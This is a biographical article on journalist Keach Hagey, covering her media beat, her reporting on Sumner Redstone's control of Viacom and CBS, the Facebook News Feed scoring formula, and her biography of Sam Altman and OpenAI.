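# Keach Hagey, from media reporter to chronicler of OpenAI

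## Early career, from the Queens Chronicle to the Wall Street Journal

Keach Hagey is an American journalist at The Wall Street Journal and the author of two business biographies. *The King of Content* (2018) is about Sumner Redstone, who controlled the broadcaster CBS and the cable and film company Viacom. *The Optimist* (2025) is about Sam Altman and OpenAI, the American artificial-intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and is its chief executive.

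Hagey wrote about media companies for many years before she covered OpenAI. She worked for five news organizations in the nine years or so before the Journal hired her in 2012. According to a Jewish Book Council biography, she covered media at four of them (The Village Voice, CBSNews.com, The National and Politico). So for most of that time she wrote about the news business itself, including who owned it and what the owners could do to their employees.

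### Evansville, Stanford and Queens

Hagey comes from Evansville, Indiana. She returned in October 2018 to speak at the University of Southern Indiana about her first book. WNIN, the local public broadcaster, announced the visit in *WSJ Reporter Keach Hagey Talks New Book* (2018). The university's student newspaper, The Shield, covered the talk in *Wall Street Journal reporter visits USI, inspires students*, which includes her account of how she got into journalism. "It wasn't a straight line," she told the students. She said that she, like many of her friends, had followed whatever made her curious. She described herself as a "radio nerd" in college, but she moved to New York straight after graduating and spent a few years in a job outside journalism.

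She was in Stanford's class of 2000. The Shield says she studied English and French, while other biographical summaries list a bachelor's and a master's degree, both in English literature. Both accounts could be true if French was a second subject in her bachelor's degree, but no source resolves the difference.

Hagey began working in journalism around 2003, and her first newspaper job was at the Queens Chronicle, a weekly in New York City. Before 2007 she also wrote bar reviews for New York magazine and listings for the New York Press, a free weekly, according to the gossip site Gawker. She also played in a post-punk band. Asked years later for the worst thing she had ever said to an editor, she said in Adweek's *The FishbowlDC Interview With Politico's Keach Hagey* that she had once turned down a zoning board meeting because of band practice. She did not name the editor, but papers like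 the Chronicle regularly cover zoning boards.

### Wayne Barrett and The Village Voice

In October 2006 Hagey became an investigative reporting intern at The Village Voice, New York's best-known alternative weekly. She worked for Wayne Barrett, who spent nearly 40 years at the paper going after landlords, attorneys general and mayors, according to a New Republic tribute by another of his interns. Barrett had also published an early biography of Donald Trump in 1992.

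Barrett had many unpaid or barely experienced helpers on his investigations. When he left the Voice in January 2011, a friend and colleague wrote in Type Investigations (2011) of his "guerrilla force of interns". One of them, who started at 17, recalled in Common Dreams (2017) that the work was mostly hunting for obscure documents in offices all over the city. Interns who came back without the document went straight out again, and one day this meant three trips to a federal records repository in Bayonne, New Jersey. Another helper, who was 24, recalled in The New Republic that he spent his first day phoning one source after another and was so flustered that he forgot the office number.

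These are other people's memories of the job, which Hagey held for only a few months. But they describe learning to report through records and phone calls, and Hagey used both in her later work on Redstone, which relied on court files. It is hard to say how much of that she owed to Barrett. The Village Voice's *Wayne Barrett* page includes one trace of the internship, "How He Got That Story", an article of 9 January 2007 that Hagey wrote with Luke Jerod Kummer.

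Early in 2007 the paper promoted Hagey from intern to writer of Press Clips, its column about the press, which it wanted to revive. According to Gawker, it had first approached nearly every media reporter in town. Gawker also reported, teasingly, that Hagey believed or had once believed that the Bush administration was pushing the United States toward "economic feudalism". Press Clips traditionally included political opinion, so this did not disqualify her.

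The column's concerns are clearest in *Dishonorable Non-Mention*, which Hagey published in The Village Voice on 17 April 2007. The Daily News, a New York tabloid, had just won a Pulitzer Prize for editorials about rescue workers who fell ill after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its owner, Mort Zuckerman, gave a victory speech to the staff over champagne. Hagey wrote about Juan Gonzalez, a columnist at the paper who was absent from the party and not mentioned in the speeches. In the autumn of 2001, Gonzalez had reported that the air near the ruins of the World Trade Center was far less safe than officials claimed. City and federal officials attacked the story, and the paper's editors then delayed his follow-up columns, killed some of them and put the rest at the back.

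Hagey had several kinds of evidence for this:

- Two letters of complaint. Christie Whitman, who headed the federal Environmental Protection Agency, wrote to Zuckerman and accused Gonzalez of trying to alarm people, and the paper printed her complaint within days. The head of the city's main business group called the column "a sick Halloween prank".
- Gonzalez's book about the episode, *Fallout*. This was Hagey's source for a deputy mayor's call to a top editor and for what happened to the columns.
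- Interviews with named people. Ed Kosner, the editor in 2001, did not remember any such calls but granted that people in positions of authority had complained. Zuckerman stood by the paper's conduct. Arthur Browne, one of the prizewinning editorial writers, regretted not having mentioned Gonzalez at the celebration.
- Members of the newsroom staff, without names, who put some of the "muted applause" down to the old quarrel.

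The last group are unnamed sources, people whose identity the reporter knows but does not publish, usually because they could lose a job or a friendship by talking. With an anonymous tip, the reporter does not know who is talking either. Unnamed sources help reporters get information that organizations want to keep private, but only the reporter can judge whether a source witnessed the events or has a grudge. This was a small drawback in the Daily News story, because the unnamed staff members described the mood of a party and Hagey had published material or named people for nearly everything else. Her reporting on OpenAI relies far more on unnamed sources.

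There is good evidence that officials and business leaders pressured the paper, since the letters exist and Kosner half-confirmed the rest. It is less certain that editors buried the columns because of this pressure. That claim comes mainly from Gonzalez, who was a party to the dispute. Hagey went further and wrote that the paper had "bowed to government and corporate pressure", and that the illnesses might have been prevented if it had not. The article offers little support for this large claim about public health.

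Hagey discussed the story on 1 May 2007 in *Dishonorable Non-Mention*, a broadcast on Democracy Now!, which Gonzalez co-hosted. The host played a recording in which Gonzalez said, as Hagey's article does not, that the metropolitan editor who backed him had set up an investigative team, and that within a week the paper demoted the editor and disbanded the team. This strengthens the case against the Daily News. But Gonzalez also said that the Daily News was the only outlet in the city that gave regular attention to the complaints from Lower Manhattan. Readers of the Voice article would not have guessed this, and it makes the paper look less like the villain and more like the only outlet where anyone fought over the coverage.

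### What a media beat consists of

A beat is the subject or set of companies that a reporter covers continuously. Most of the work is routine, such as going to annual meetings, reading company filings, noting who has been hired or pushed out, and keeping in touch with people who may have nothing to tell for months. The Village Voice's *Keach Hagey* archive lists twenty pieces between 5 February and 24 April 2007, many of them about small events. On 26 February Hagey reported that the magazine Arthur was closing, and on 10 April that it was coming back. A reporter who writes enough of these pieces learns who makes the decisions, and those people start returning the reporter's calls.

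Hagey began writing about media owners fairly soon after taking up the beat. *Having Won a Pulitzer for Exposing Data Mining*, published in The Village Voice on 24 April 2007, began as a report on the annual stockholders' meeting of The New York Times Company. It mainly poked fun at the company. Two Times reporters had won a Pulitzer for revealing that the National Security Agency was sifting through ordinary citizens' data without warrants, and now the chief executive, Janet Robinson, told investors that the company would use "data mining" to study visitors to its website. Hagey raised the privacy concern with Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, who asked what would happen when the government subpoenaed the records.

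The same article mentions that Morgan Stanley and other investors had complained about the Times's two classes of shares, which kept the powerful voting shares from unwelcome buyers. Arthur Sulzberger, the chairman and publisher, answered that Google had two classes as well. To see why investors object, suppose a company has 10 million voting shares and 90 million nonvoting shares. A family with 6 million of the voting shares owns 6 percent of the company and wins every vote. The other investors can complain or sell their shares, but they cannot replace the management.

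To learn why a company like this did something, a reporter has to find out what the controlling owner wants. The owner chooses the board, the board hires and fires the chief executive, and at a newspaper someone further down picks the editor. Succession also becomes business news, because when the owner grows old or falls ill, control of the company can depend on a will, a trust or a quarrel between relatives. This is roughly how Hagey, who started out writing about magazines and websites, ended up reading inheritance documents to cover Redstone.

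She also reported on a smaller example in her own office, the Voice's change of editor in February and March 2007, when Tony Ortega replaced David Blum. Ortega was the paper's sixth editor in less than two years, according to the media trade site Mediabistro. He had spent the previous twelve years at other weeklies, including Phoenix New Times, the first paper in the chain that by then owned the Voice.

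Unlike most reporters, media reporters always work for a company in the industry they cover, and sometimes for one of the companies they write about. Hagey ran into this problem repeatedly. By the end of November 2007 she was writing for CBSNews.com, which made Redstone her ultimate boss about a decade before she published his biography.

### Abu Dhabi, Washington and the Journal

Hagey next worked at The National, a new English-language daily in Abu Dhabi, where she covered the business of media in the Middle East. The paper's first issue came out on 17 April 2008, and Kadragic (2024), in *Media in the UAE*, calls it possibly the last launch of a major daily newspaper anywhere in the world. While American newspapers were losing their classified advertising to websites, The National was recruiting in Britain, the United States and Canada and paying very well, with at least one salary of £320,000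 a year. Martin Newland, a former editor of London's Daily Telegraph, ran it for the first 14 months. Semafor has described the paper as a springboard to bigger careers for journalists including Hagey.

Columbia Journalism Review explained in a report from inside the newsroom that Newland's employer was a media conglomerate owned by a sovereign wealth fund, which Abu Dhabi's rulers controlled. The report describes an editorial meeting about allegations involving a set of videotapes. Newland told his editors to be very careful. The paper would publish nothing until the tapes appeared online or on television, and then, he said, it would have to act "or we'll be told not to". When the foreign editor mentioned that a reporter already had an interview with a lawyer in the case, Newland ordered the reporter to drop it.

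That scene shows the conditions under which people at The National covered anything close to the rulers, though Hagey does not appear in it and it should not be read as a description of her own work. The media business was close to the rulers, since the paper's parent company was a media firm. In the Daily News story, officials had complained to an owner and his editors. The officials in Abu Dhabi were in effect the owner, and the editor could hold a story back before anyone complained.

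From there Hagey moved to Washington to work for Politico, the political news outlet. According to Adweek's *Politico Begins Replacing Calderone*, she was one of at least two reporters Politico wanted as replacements for Michael Calderone, a media blogger who had left for Yahoo! News the month before. The blog was then running under the interim name "On Media". At Politico she covered the overlap between media and politics. The move took her from a government-owned paper back to an American news company.

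The Journal hired Hagey in March 2012, with a start date in mid-April. Martin Peers, the editor in charge of its media and marketing coverage, announced the appointment in a staff memo that Talking Biz News published. According to the memo, Hagey would cover newspapers, magazines and online news, while Shalini Ramachandran would cover cable operators, Christopher Stewart television, and John Jannarone the major media companies.

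Hagey's share of the beat again included her own employer, since the Journal belonged to News Corporation, which Rupert Murdoch controlled through a special class of voting stock. She did not cover Redstone's companies at first, but by the time *The King of Content* appeared in 2018, she was covering the large media companies, including Viacom.

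## Court records and leaked documents in the coverage of Redstone and Facebook

Around 2014, about two years after joining the Journal, Hagey moved from covering newspapers and magazines to covering television and the large media companies. Her beat included Viacom, Time Warner, Discovery Communications and 21st Century Fox, according to Liepman Literary Agency's *The King of Content*, a pitch for her first book written when Redstone was 93. Viacom owned Paramount Pictures, MTV and Nickelodeon, and in 2016 it was the subject of an unusually public fight for control.

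### The fight over Viacom

In May 2016 Redstone broke with two men who had been close to him for many years, Viacom's chief executive, Philippe Dauman, and the board member George Abrams. He also dismissed two former girlfriends who had been looking after him, one of whom took legal action. His granddaughter Keryn Redstone alleged that his daughter, Shari Redstone, was behind this and had swayed him when he could no longer decide for himself.

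KCUR's *Legal Drama Surrounds 93-Year-Old Media Mogul Sumner Redstone* (2016), a public radio summary from early June, reported that Redstone had fired both men. This was at best premature in Dauman's case, because Fortune's *Here Are All the Ways Viacom Has Become a Hot Mess* (2016) still called him the chief executive on 17 June. By then several Viacom directors faced removal and were going to court to stop it. They had won approval at the annual meeting only three months earlier, and each stood to lose between $300,000 and $400,000 a year in stock and cash. By December Viacom had a new chief executive, Robert Bakish.

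Viacom later told its stockholders that Redstone alone voted the family trust's shares until his death or incapacity, when the vote would pass to the trustees. If a court had found him incapable, control of two public companies could have changed hands. His health was therefore business news, and Liepman Literary Agency credits Hagey with front-page scoops on his first mental competency test and on his attempt to buy out his daughter for $1 billion. The agency also says Hagey was "consistently ahead of the competition," but that claim needs some discounting because the agency was selling her book.

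The judgment of other business journalists is better evidence. In March 2017 the Society of American Business Editors and Writers (SABEW) awarded *The Power Struggle Inside Viacom*, the Journal's 2016 coverage by Hagey, Joe Flint and Amol Sharma, first place for media and entertainment reporting at large outlets. They shared the prize with a Bloomberg Businessweek team that had covered Snapchat. In SABEW's *2016 Best in Business Honorees with Judges' Comments*, the judges praised the Viacom coverage for its "classic, well-sourced beat reporting" and lack of "breathless voyeurism". It is hard to say how much of the work was Hagey's, since the prize went to a team. Fortune also covered the story, and won the same category for smaller outlets with an article on Redstone's decline.

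### Ten percent of the stock, 80 percent of the votes

Redstone controlled Viacom and CBS through National Amusements, his family's company. In a 2018 Marketplace radio interview, *Why we're still talking about Sumner Redstone*, Hagey described National Amusements as a drive-in theater company that still runs movie theaters and "just happens to also own the controlling stock of Viacom and CBS".

Like The New York Times Company, Viacom had two classes of stock. Viacom's *Proxy Statement* (2019), the document that the company sent to stockholders before its annual meeting, gives the holdings in December 2018:

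| | Class A (voting) | Class B (nonvoting) | Both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 49,430,905 | 353,448,290 | 402,879,195 |
| National Amusements | 39,442,332 | 371,300 | 39,813,632 |
| National Amusements' share | 79.8% | 0.1% | 9.9% |

National Amusements owned just under a tenth of Viacom but cast almost four fifths of the votes. The Class B shares, which made up 88 percent of the stock, carried no votes. Viacom told its stockholders before the meeting that National Amusements' votes would be enough to decide every item.

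There was another layer above this. A trust that Redstone controlled had 80 percent of the votes in National Amusements, and a trust that his daughter controlled had the other 20 percent. So he could decide how National Amusements voted, and National Amusements could decide everything else. The figures for CBS were nearly the same. In an ownership report, CBS put National Amusements at 79.7 percent of the votes and 10.4 percent of the stock in June 2018. (OpenAI, Hagey's later subject, separates control from investment differently, through a nonprofit board.)

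In May 2018, the directors of CBS tested the limits of voting control. Shari Redstone wanted to merge CBS with Viacom, and the CBS board planned to issue a stock dividend that would have cut National Amusements' share of the votes from 80 percent to 17, according to Courthouse News Service. To do this, the dividend would have to give new voting shares to people who had few or none, bringing each holder's votes closer to their financial stake. CBS asked a Delaware court to stop National Amusements from using its votes to protect itself before the directors could meet, but the judge, Andre Bouchard, refused.

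It is also easy to read too much into the ruling. Bouchard found CBS's allegations "sufficient to state a colorable claim for breach of fiduciary duty" against Shari Redstone and National Amusements, as quoted in Axios' *Court rules for Shari Redstone, against CBS* (2018). A colorable claim is one plausible enough for a court to hear, and Bouchard had not decided whether this one was true. The two sides had settled by October 2018, when *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV* (Kotler and McDonald, 2018) discussed what lawyers could learn from the dispute, so no trial tested the claim.

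### What *The King of Content* argues

The book came out in June 2018, a few weeks after the ruling. It is about how Redstone built a legal structure to keep control of his companies forever, and how that structure failed. Redstone used to joke with reporters that he needed no succession plan because he was never going to die. Hagey told Marketplace that he "kind of meant it", and that he thought he could "lawyer his way beyond the afterlife". In her view, he mishandled the succession partly because he did not just leave everything to his family.

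Hagey's book begins in Ukraine in the late 19th century and follows Sumner Redstone's family to Boston's West End, where his father, Mickey, went into business with bookmakers and bootleggers, according to the publisher's summary in Jewish Book Council's *The King of Content* (2018). The summary says antisemitism was part of what kept Mickey in the underworld. Sumner instead went to Boston Latin School and Harvard, and spent an entire career running movie theaters. He bought shares of film studios on the side, which went so well that he looked for something larger. He was about 63 when he took over Viacom.

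The 2016 fight was not the family's first. Burke (2020), in *Family business lessons from Redstone bio 'The King of Content'*, describes how Redstone spent his life wresting ownership from relatives, including his brother and his son, Brent. Redstone's father had wanted the company to stay a family business, but Redstone ended up with 80 percent of it after years of lawsuits in which people accused him of self-dealing, fraud and even tax evasion. The agency's pitch had called him "self-made", but Burke, after reading the finished book, thought he was hardly that.

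Shari Redstone's path to power is the part that Burke calls the highlight. Her father had set up an irrevocable voting trust, which was to put National Amusements in the hands of a few trusted business advisers once he died or became incapacitated. Shari would have had 20 percent of the votes and no way to win. She had two obstacles to deal with:

- The advisers and their future votes. She managed to take over, or in Burke's word "defang", the voting powers in the trust before they went to people outside the family.
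- The two girlfriends. They had become her father's agents under his health care power of attorney, the document that lets someone else make medical decisions for a patient, and Burke writes that they "reigned supreme" over him for several years.

When the book appeared, Hagey was telling interviewers that Shari was in control, and that many people close to Sumner said he had not wanted this. She is more careful on the book's last page, where she writes that as long as nobody declared Sumner incompetent, "it will be he who must technically decide" whether to merge or sell the companies. Both can be true, since the shares were legally his to vote but he could no longer talk.

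CBS had earlier disclosed, after checking with National Amusements, that Redstone controlled the family company through his trust. In CBS's ownership report for that same June, National Amusements declined to confirm that he currently did. It would confirm only that the trust had 80 percent of the votes and that he alone cast them until his incapacity or death. The public record showed who had the right to vote the shares, but to learn who was making the decisions, a reporter had to find people who had been in the house.

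### Lawsuits as a source

Liepman Literary Agency lists hundreds of pages of legal documents among Hagey's sources for her Redstone book, along with dozens of interviews with board members, lawyers, bankers, rival executives, relatives, neighbors and staff inside Redstone's mansion. She reconstructed scenes from the 1980s and 1990s with eyewitnesses and, in some cases, video. The agency's list predates the finished book, and the agency had an interest in making the research sound extensive. But the bookseller Angus & Robertson repeats the figure for the documents in its description of the published book. It also describes the fallout from Redstone's 2002 divorce from Phyllis, his wife of 52 years, as central to the family's lawsuits.

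The Redstone family's frequent lawsuits against each other are useful to a biographer. National Amusements was private, and private companies publish very little, but in court its owners had to describe its trusts, its shares and their dealings with each other. However, lawyers write court papers to win, so a biographer needs other support for an accusation before treating it as fact. *Keach Hagey on her new book, 'The King of Content'* (Masters, 2018) notes that Phyllis Redstone alleged physical and emotional abuse. Divorce papers can establish that a spouse made such an accusation and when, but not that it is true. Routine details are usually the most reliable. If both sides attach the same trust agreement and argue about what it means, its wording is probably not in doubt.

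Court records also overrepresent conflict, because people sue over control and money when they have fallen out. A biography based on them will make its subject's life seem more quarrelsome than it was. Hagey's interviews offer some protection against this, though many of the people who knew Redstone well also took sides in those disputes.

### Reception and aftermath

Burke, an executive in residence at Washington University's business school, found *The King of Content* very well researched. He wrote that it contained much that earlier accounts in Vanity Fair and the Journal had not covered. This is a compliment, since Hagey had written some of those accounts herself. The publisher, Open Road Media, quotes The Washington Post calling the book "an epic story", but a line on a sales page is weak evidence of the reviewer's overall opinion.

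Burke's one complaint is that Hagey never added up what Redstone's rule cost his relatives and the public shareholders. Burke blames Redstone and Dauman for inflated executive pay and missed opportunities, and mentions a $500 million loss on the video game company Midway. The criticism is fair. The case against letting a tenth of the stock control a company is that the other shareholders may pay for the controlling owner's mistakes, and a reader of a business biography would like to know how much they paid. Burke does not attempt the calculation either, which is hard because it requires guessing what Viacom and CBS would have been worth under someone else.

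Shari Redstone wanted CBS and Viacom to merge, and her family's company, National Amusements, first asked Viacom to consider it in a letter in September 2016. According to Viacom's annual report for 2018, the letter also ruled out any deal that would cost National Amusements control. The companies agreed in August 2019 to combine as ViacomCBS, with a joint market value of $30.5 billion. Cleary Gottlieb's *National Amusements in $30.5 Billion Merger of CBS and Viacom* (2019) confirms that National Amusements promised enough votes to guarantee approval. Sumner Redstone died on 11 August 2020. Five years later, David Ellison's company Skydance completed its $8 billion purchase of the business, by then called Paramount Global, and the family gave up the control Sumner had fought for. *Shari's side of the story* (Masters, 2025) reports that Shari Redstone afterwards described her doubts about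 Ellison to The New York Times.

### From media owners to Facebook

Burke lists a failed attempt to buy Facebook in its early days among Redstone's missed chances. By 2021 Facebook had nearly three billion users, and Hagey was writing about what it did to publishers and politics. She co-wrote the third article in the Facebook Files, the Journal's series on the company's leaked internal documents. The copy in the record of a December 2021 congressional hearing has two names on it, hers and Jeff Horwitz's. Horwitz seems to have been the main contributor to the series as a whole. In *The Algorithm Tweaks Won't Save Us*, the journalist Warzel singled him out when describing its first four stories.

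Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, examined Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed, the personalized scroll of posts where users spent most of their time. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the company would favor interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, for the sake of users' well-being. According to internal documents, the change was also a response to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017 and to employees' fear that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

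Publishers depended on the News Feed for readers, which makes this a media story as much as a technology story. In the first half of 2018 BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13 percent from the previous six months, and Breitbart's fell 46 percent. More than a dozen publishing executives told the reporters that the change had finally convinced them they could not rely on Facebook. The Journal had its own interest in the subject, because its owner, News Corp, had a commercial agreement to supply news through Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz disclosed the agreement in one sentence, without giving a sum.

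### How Facebook scored a post

Facebook built a formula to measure how much "meaningful social interaction" a post set off, and arranged the feed to encourage as much of it as possible. Hagey and Horwitz published the points:

- A like was worth 1 point.
- A reaction (one of the emotion emojis), a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5.
- A significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP was worth 30.

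Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. The article does not give the size of the multipliers or define a "significant" comment.

Take an invented post that collects 100 likes, 20 angry-face reactions, 10 reshares without text and 15 significant comments. Before multipliers, its score is:

(100 × 1) + (20 × 5) + (10 × 5) + (15 × 30) = 100 + 100 + 50 + 450 = 700

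The comments make up about a tenth of the interactions but nearly two thirds of the score. The published values are the same for kind and unkind comments, so fifteen comments from people insulting each other would add as much to the score as fifteen congratulating the author, or as 450 likes.

Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook about this in the autumn of 2018. One BuzzFeed post, about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The comments alone would have been worth 480,000 points if they all counted as significant. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had an obvious interest in a different formula, as the article points out.

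### What the memos establish

Facebook's own data scientists took the complaint seriously. They wrote of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news", and found misinformation and violent material unusually common among reshares. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 percent. Researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India. But the change also slowed the fall in comments, according to the documents, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful.

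These memos are strong evidence of what people inside Facebook believed and told their superiors, because those people were not writing for the public and had less reason than a press officer to flatter the company. The memos are weaker evidence that the formula made politics angrier. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behavior, and the party had a motive to blame the algorithm. The article also cites an outside firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43 percent in 15 months. But that period began in the autumn of 2017, before the change, with clashes over Catalan separatism that could explain much of the rise.

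The other difficulty is that someone chose which documents to take out of Facebook, and the reporters chose which passages to print. Many of the memos came from the company's "integrity" team, whose job was to look for problems. Readers cannot check how often other teams disagreed, because the leaked documents have no equivalent of the other side's filing in a lawsuit.

The evidence for Zuckerberg's part in the story comes from one such memo. In the spring of 2020, Facebook had stopped boosting civic and health posts based on how likely people far down a chain of reshares were to share or comment on them. Early tests suggested that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further. She wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with the interaction score.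 The memo is Stepanov's account of a meeting, but she wrote it at the time for people who would have to act on it.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone responded that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is reasonable, but the researchers had made a narrower claim. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people would exploit any such system and that the integrity team was there to limit the damage. The month before, Facebook had announced that it would put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Asked about this, Backstrom said the company had done it because the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. His explanation is close to what the data scientists had been writing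 since 2018, at least on politics.

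## Interviews with Sam Altman and the making of The Optimist

The Facebook memos were useful partly because they were not meant for the public. Sam Altman, by contrast, speaks to the public constantly and very well. Hagey's second book draws on interviews with him and with people who have known him since childhood. She describes persuasion as his main talent, so the book's reliability depends a good deal on how she handled him as a subject.

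### The 2023 profile

Hagey and Berber Jin, a colleague at the Journal, published "The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader" in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They visited OpenAI and interviewed Altman for about three hours. The contradictions were largely about money. Altman had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, arguing that profit was a dangerous motive for developing powerful AI, and he told the reporters that he had no direct financial stake in it. But by then OpenAI had a for-profit arm and billions from Microsoft.

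Altman's statement about his stake shows the limits of even a long interview. *The Optimist's Gambit*, TWiT's AI-written and human-edited summary of a podcast interview with Hagey, says she later learned that Altman personally owned OpenAI's startup fund, which the board had believed was part of OpenAI. OpenAI has said that putting the fund in his name was a temporary convenience. Altman's statement to the Journal may have been true in the sense he intended, but readers of the profile could not have known to question it.

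### A subject who did not want a biography

The profile led to a book contract with W. W. Norton. Hagey planned a write-around, a profile reported without its subject's cooperation. The reporter interviews the subject's friends, enemies and former colleagues, reads whatever documents exist, and sends the subject a list of questions near the end. Much of her first book must have worked this way, since Redstone could no longer talk by the time it was published.

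Altman was unhappy about the project, and he and Hagey negotiated for a long time before he agreed to take part. He then gave her several long interviews. W. W. Norton's *The Optimist*, the publisher's page for the book, puts the total at "more than two hundred interviews". (A longer description on the bookselling site Tertulia has more than 250, plus hours with Altman.)

Altman had two objections to a biography, according to passages from the book quoted in Ian Haworth's Washington Free Beacon review, *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. He objected to "the warping of history that comes when one person gets imputed onto a ...", which he thought unfair to everyone else who did the work. He was also superstitious about celebrating too early, and thought the book was "a decade or two premature".

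The first objection is reasonable, since other people did most of the research at OpenAI. Hagey answers in the book that we have all "collectively stepped into a science fiction short story" and that Altman is the one writing it. She also includes short biographies of many of the other people in the book. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he came back, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI would have been much the same under somebody else.

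Haworth agreed with Altman on the second objection and thought the book was an attempt to cash in on a famous name before any bubble burst. It is too early to judge what Altman has achieved, but investors, employees and lawmakers have to decide now whether to trust him, and a biography published in 2045 would come too late to help them.

### Altman's father, science fiction and money

One of Hagey's main claims is that Altman's father, Jerry, influenced him more than people realize. Jerry, who died in 2018, worked on affordable housing, and Hagey thinks Altman's interest in politics and social projects comes partly from him. Altman's choice of projects gives this some support. A starred Kirkus review of *The Optimist* quotes Hagey on one venture that combined AI, affordable housing and universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Still, this kind of influence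 is very hard to check. Many people whose parents worked in housing never fund a basic income, and the best witnesses to the relationship are relatives who loved both men.

The childhood stories have a similar weakness. Altman told Hagey that as a boy in St. Louis he already thought computers would someday learn to think. At the start of college he supposedly wrote down what he wanted to work on, with AI first, then nuclear energy and education. The stories may well be true, but Altman was the most famous person in AI by the time Hagey collected them, and people tend to remember the parts of childhood that fit what came later. Haworth complains that "supposedly pivotal experiences with computers" are a cliché of technology journalism.

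Science fiction plays a larger part in the book than one might expect in a business biography. Hagey begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who believes that a superhuman machine built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The investor Peter Thiel was a mentor to both Yudkowsky and Altman. In a scene that Kirkus Reviews highlights, an AI entrepreneur tells Elon Musk that superintelligent AI is the most important thing in the world. Musk replies that taking humans to Mars is more important, and the entrepreneur says that is fine as long as a rogue AI does not follow them there. Musk goes quiet because he has never thought of it. He later co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others. Hagey's point is that the people with the money took such ideas seriously.

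Hagey thinks Altman's greatest gift is raising money. She told TWiT that he is a "fantastic salesman" whose "true superpower is as a fundraiser", and said on the podcast Keen On America that he could "sell ice to people in northern climates". In *The Optimist*, Hagey (2025) writes that one deal taught Altman that "the way to get things done is to just be really fucking persistent."

Fundraising matters more at OpenAI than at an ordinary software company because training large AI models takes enormous computing power, and a laboratory with good researchers but little money cannot keep up. Altman also needed to win over the people around him. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist*, when Musk tried to take control of OpenAI in the late 2010s, Altman stopped him by convincing directors that Musk would be hard to work with.

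### Loopt, Y Combinator and lost trust

Loopt, Altman's first company, made a phone app that let people share their location with friends. According to passages of the book quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, "much of the senior management" complained to Loopt's board that Altman sometimes said things that were not true. Later a dozen senior leaders asked the board to replace him as chief executive. The board kept him, and he sold the company for $43 million in 2012.

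Reviewers drew different reasons for the revolt from the book. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* attributes it to complaints that Altman pursued his own ideas without telling colleagues. Publishers Weekly mentions allegations that he helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code in 2009. The executives went to the board twice, so they may have had different grievances each time.

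Loopt had early money from Y Combinator, a firm that invests small sums in very young companies and coaches their founders. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, became one of Altman's mentors. He once said that you could drop Altman on an island full of cannibals, come back in five years and find that he was king. When Altman was 28, Graham and his wife and co-founder, Jessica Livingston, put him in charge of Y Combinator, which gave him influence over a large share of Silicon Valley's new companies. He was still running the firm when he helped start OpenAI in 2015.

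Hagey shows that many of the same people backed Altman at Loopt, promoted him at Y Combinator and helped him launch OpenAI. Altman used Y Combinator equity to help attract people to OpenAI, which some partners saw as a potential conflict of interest. Livingston was "surprised and hurt" to learn how much time he was spending on OpenAI, and reportedly did not speak to him for years. The Economist writes that she fired him. Graham has publicly disputed this, saying that they asked Altman to choose between the two jobs.

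A Y Combinator partner who defended Altman told Hagey that he tries to do the right thing but avoids conflict, and that "sometimes he moves so quickly that he breaks trust". OpenAI executives Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever brought similar complaints to the board before it ousted him in 2023.

The complaints come from three workplaces over about fifteen years, and mostly from different people, so one person's grudge cannot explain them all. But Hagey was writing after the ouster and had every reason to look for earlier episodes like it. Startup founders often fall out with their managers, and without knowing how often, it is hard to say how unusual Altman's record is. The evidence is good that colleagues repeatedly stopped believing what he told them, but weaker that he meant to deceive them, which his defenders deny.

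### What Altman's cooperation added

Family members and old friends are usually more willing to talk to a biographer when the subject cooperates, and The Economist notes that Hagey had access to many of Altman's. She could also put awkward questions to Altman in person. OpenAI said in its charter that it wanted to avoid a race to build AI, but the success of ChatGPT started one. According to Publishers Weekly, when Hagey confronted Altman with how the turn to profit seemed to have brought on this arms race, he mostly equivocated. His response is useful to have on the record because readers of a biography written without his cooperation would wonder whether he had a good answer.

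The risk is that the author comes to see things the subject's way. Hagey told TWiT that Altman is "so much fun to talk to" and has "a fascinating mind". She was also still covering OpenAI for the Journal and would need to speak to the company again. Two reviewers thought she had been too kind in places. The Economist's reviewer wrote that she "explains away some of Mr Altman's behaviour" as dislike of conflict and a common Silicon Valley habit of moving fast. Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, found her "sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word".

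Hashim's example is the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements. The company had pressed departing employees to sign a promise not to criticize it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. When this became public in 2024, Altman apologized and said he had not known about the threat to their equity. Hashim thought that Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, published on the same day as *The Optimist*, handled the episode better by treating Altman's explanation as another lie.

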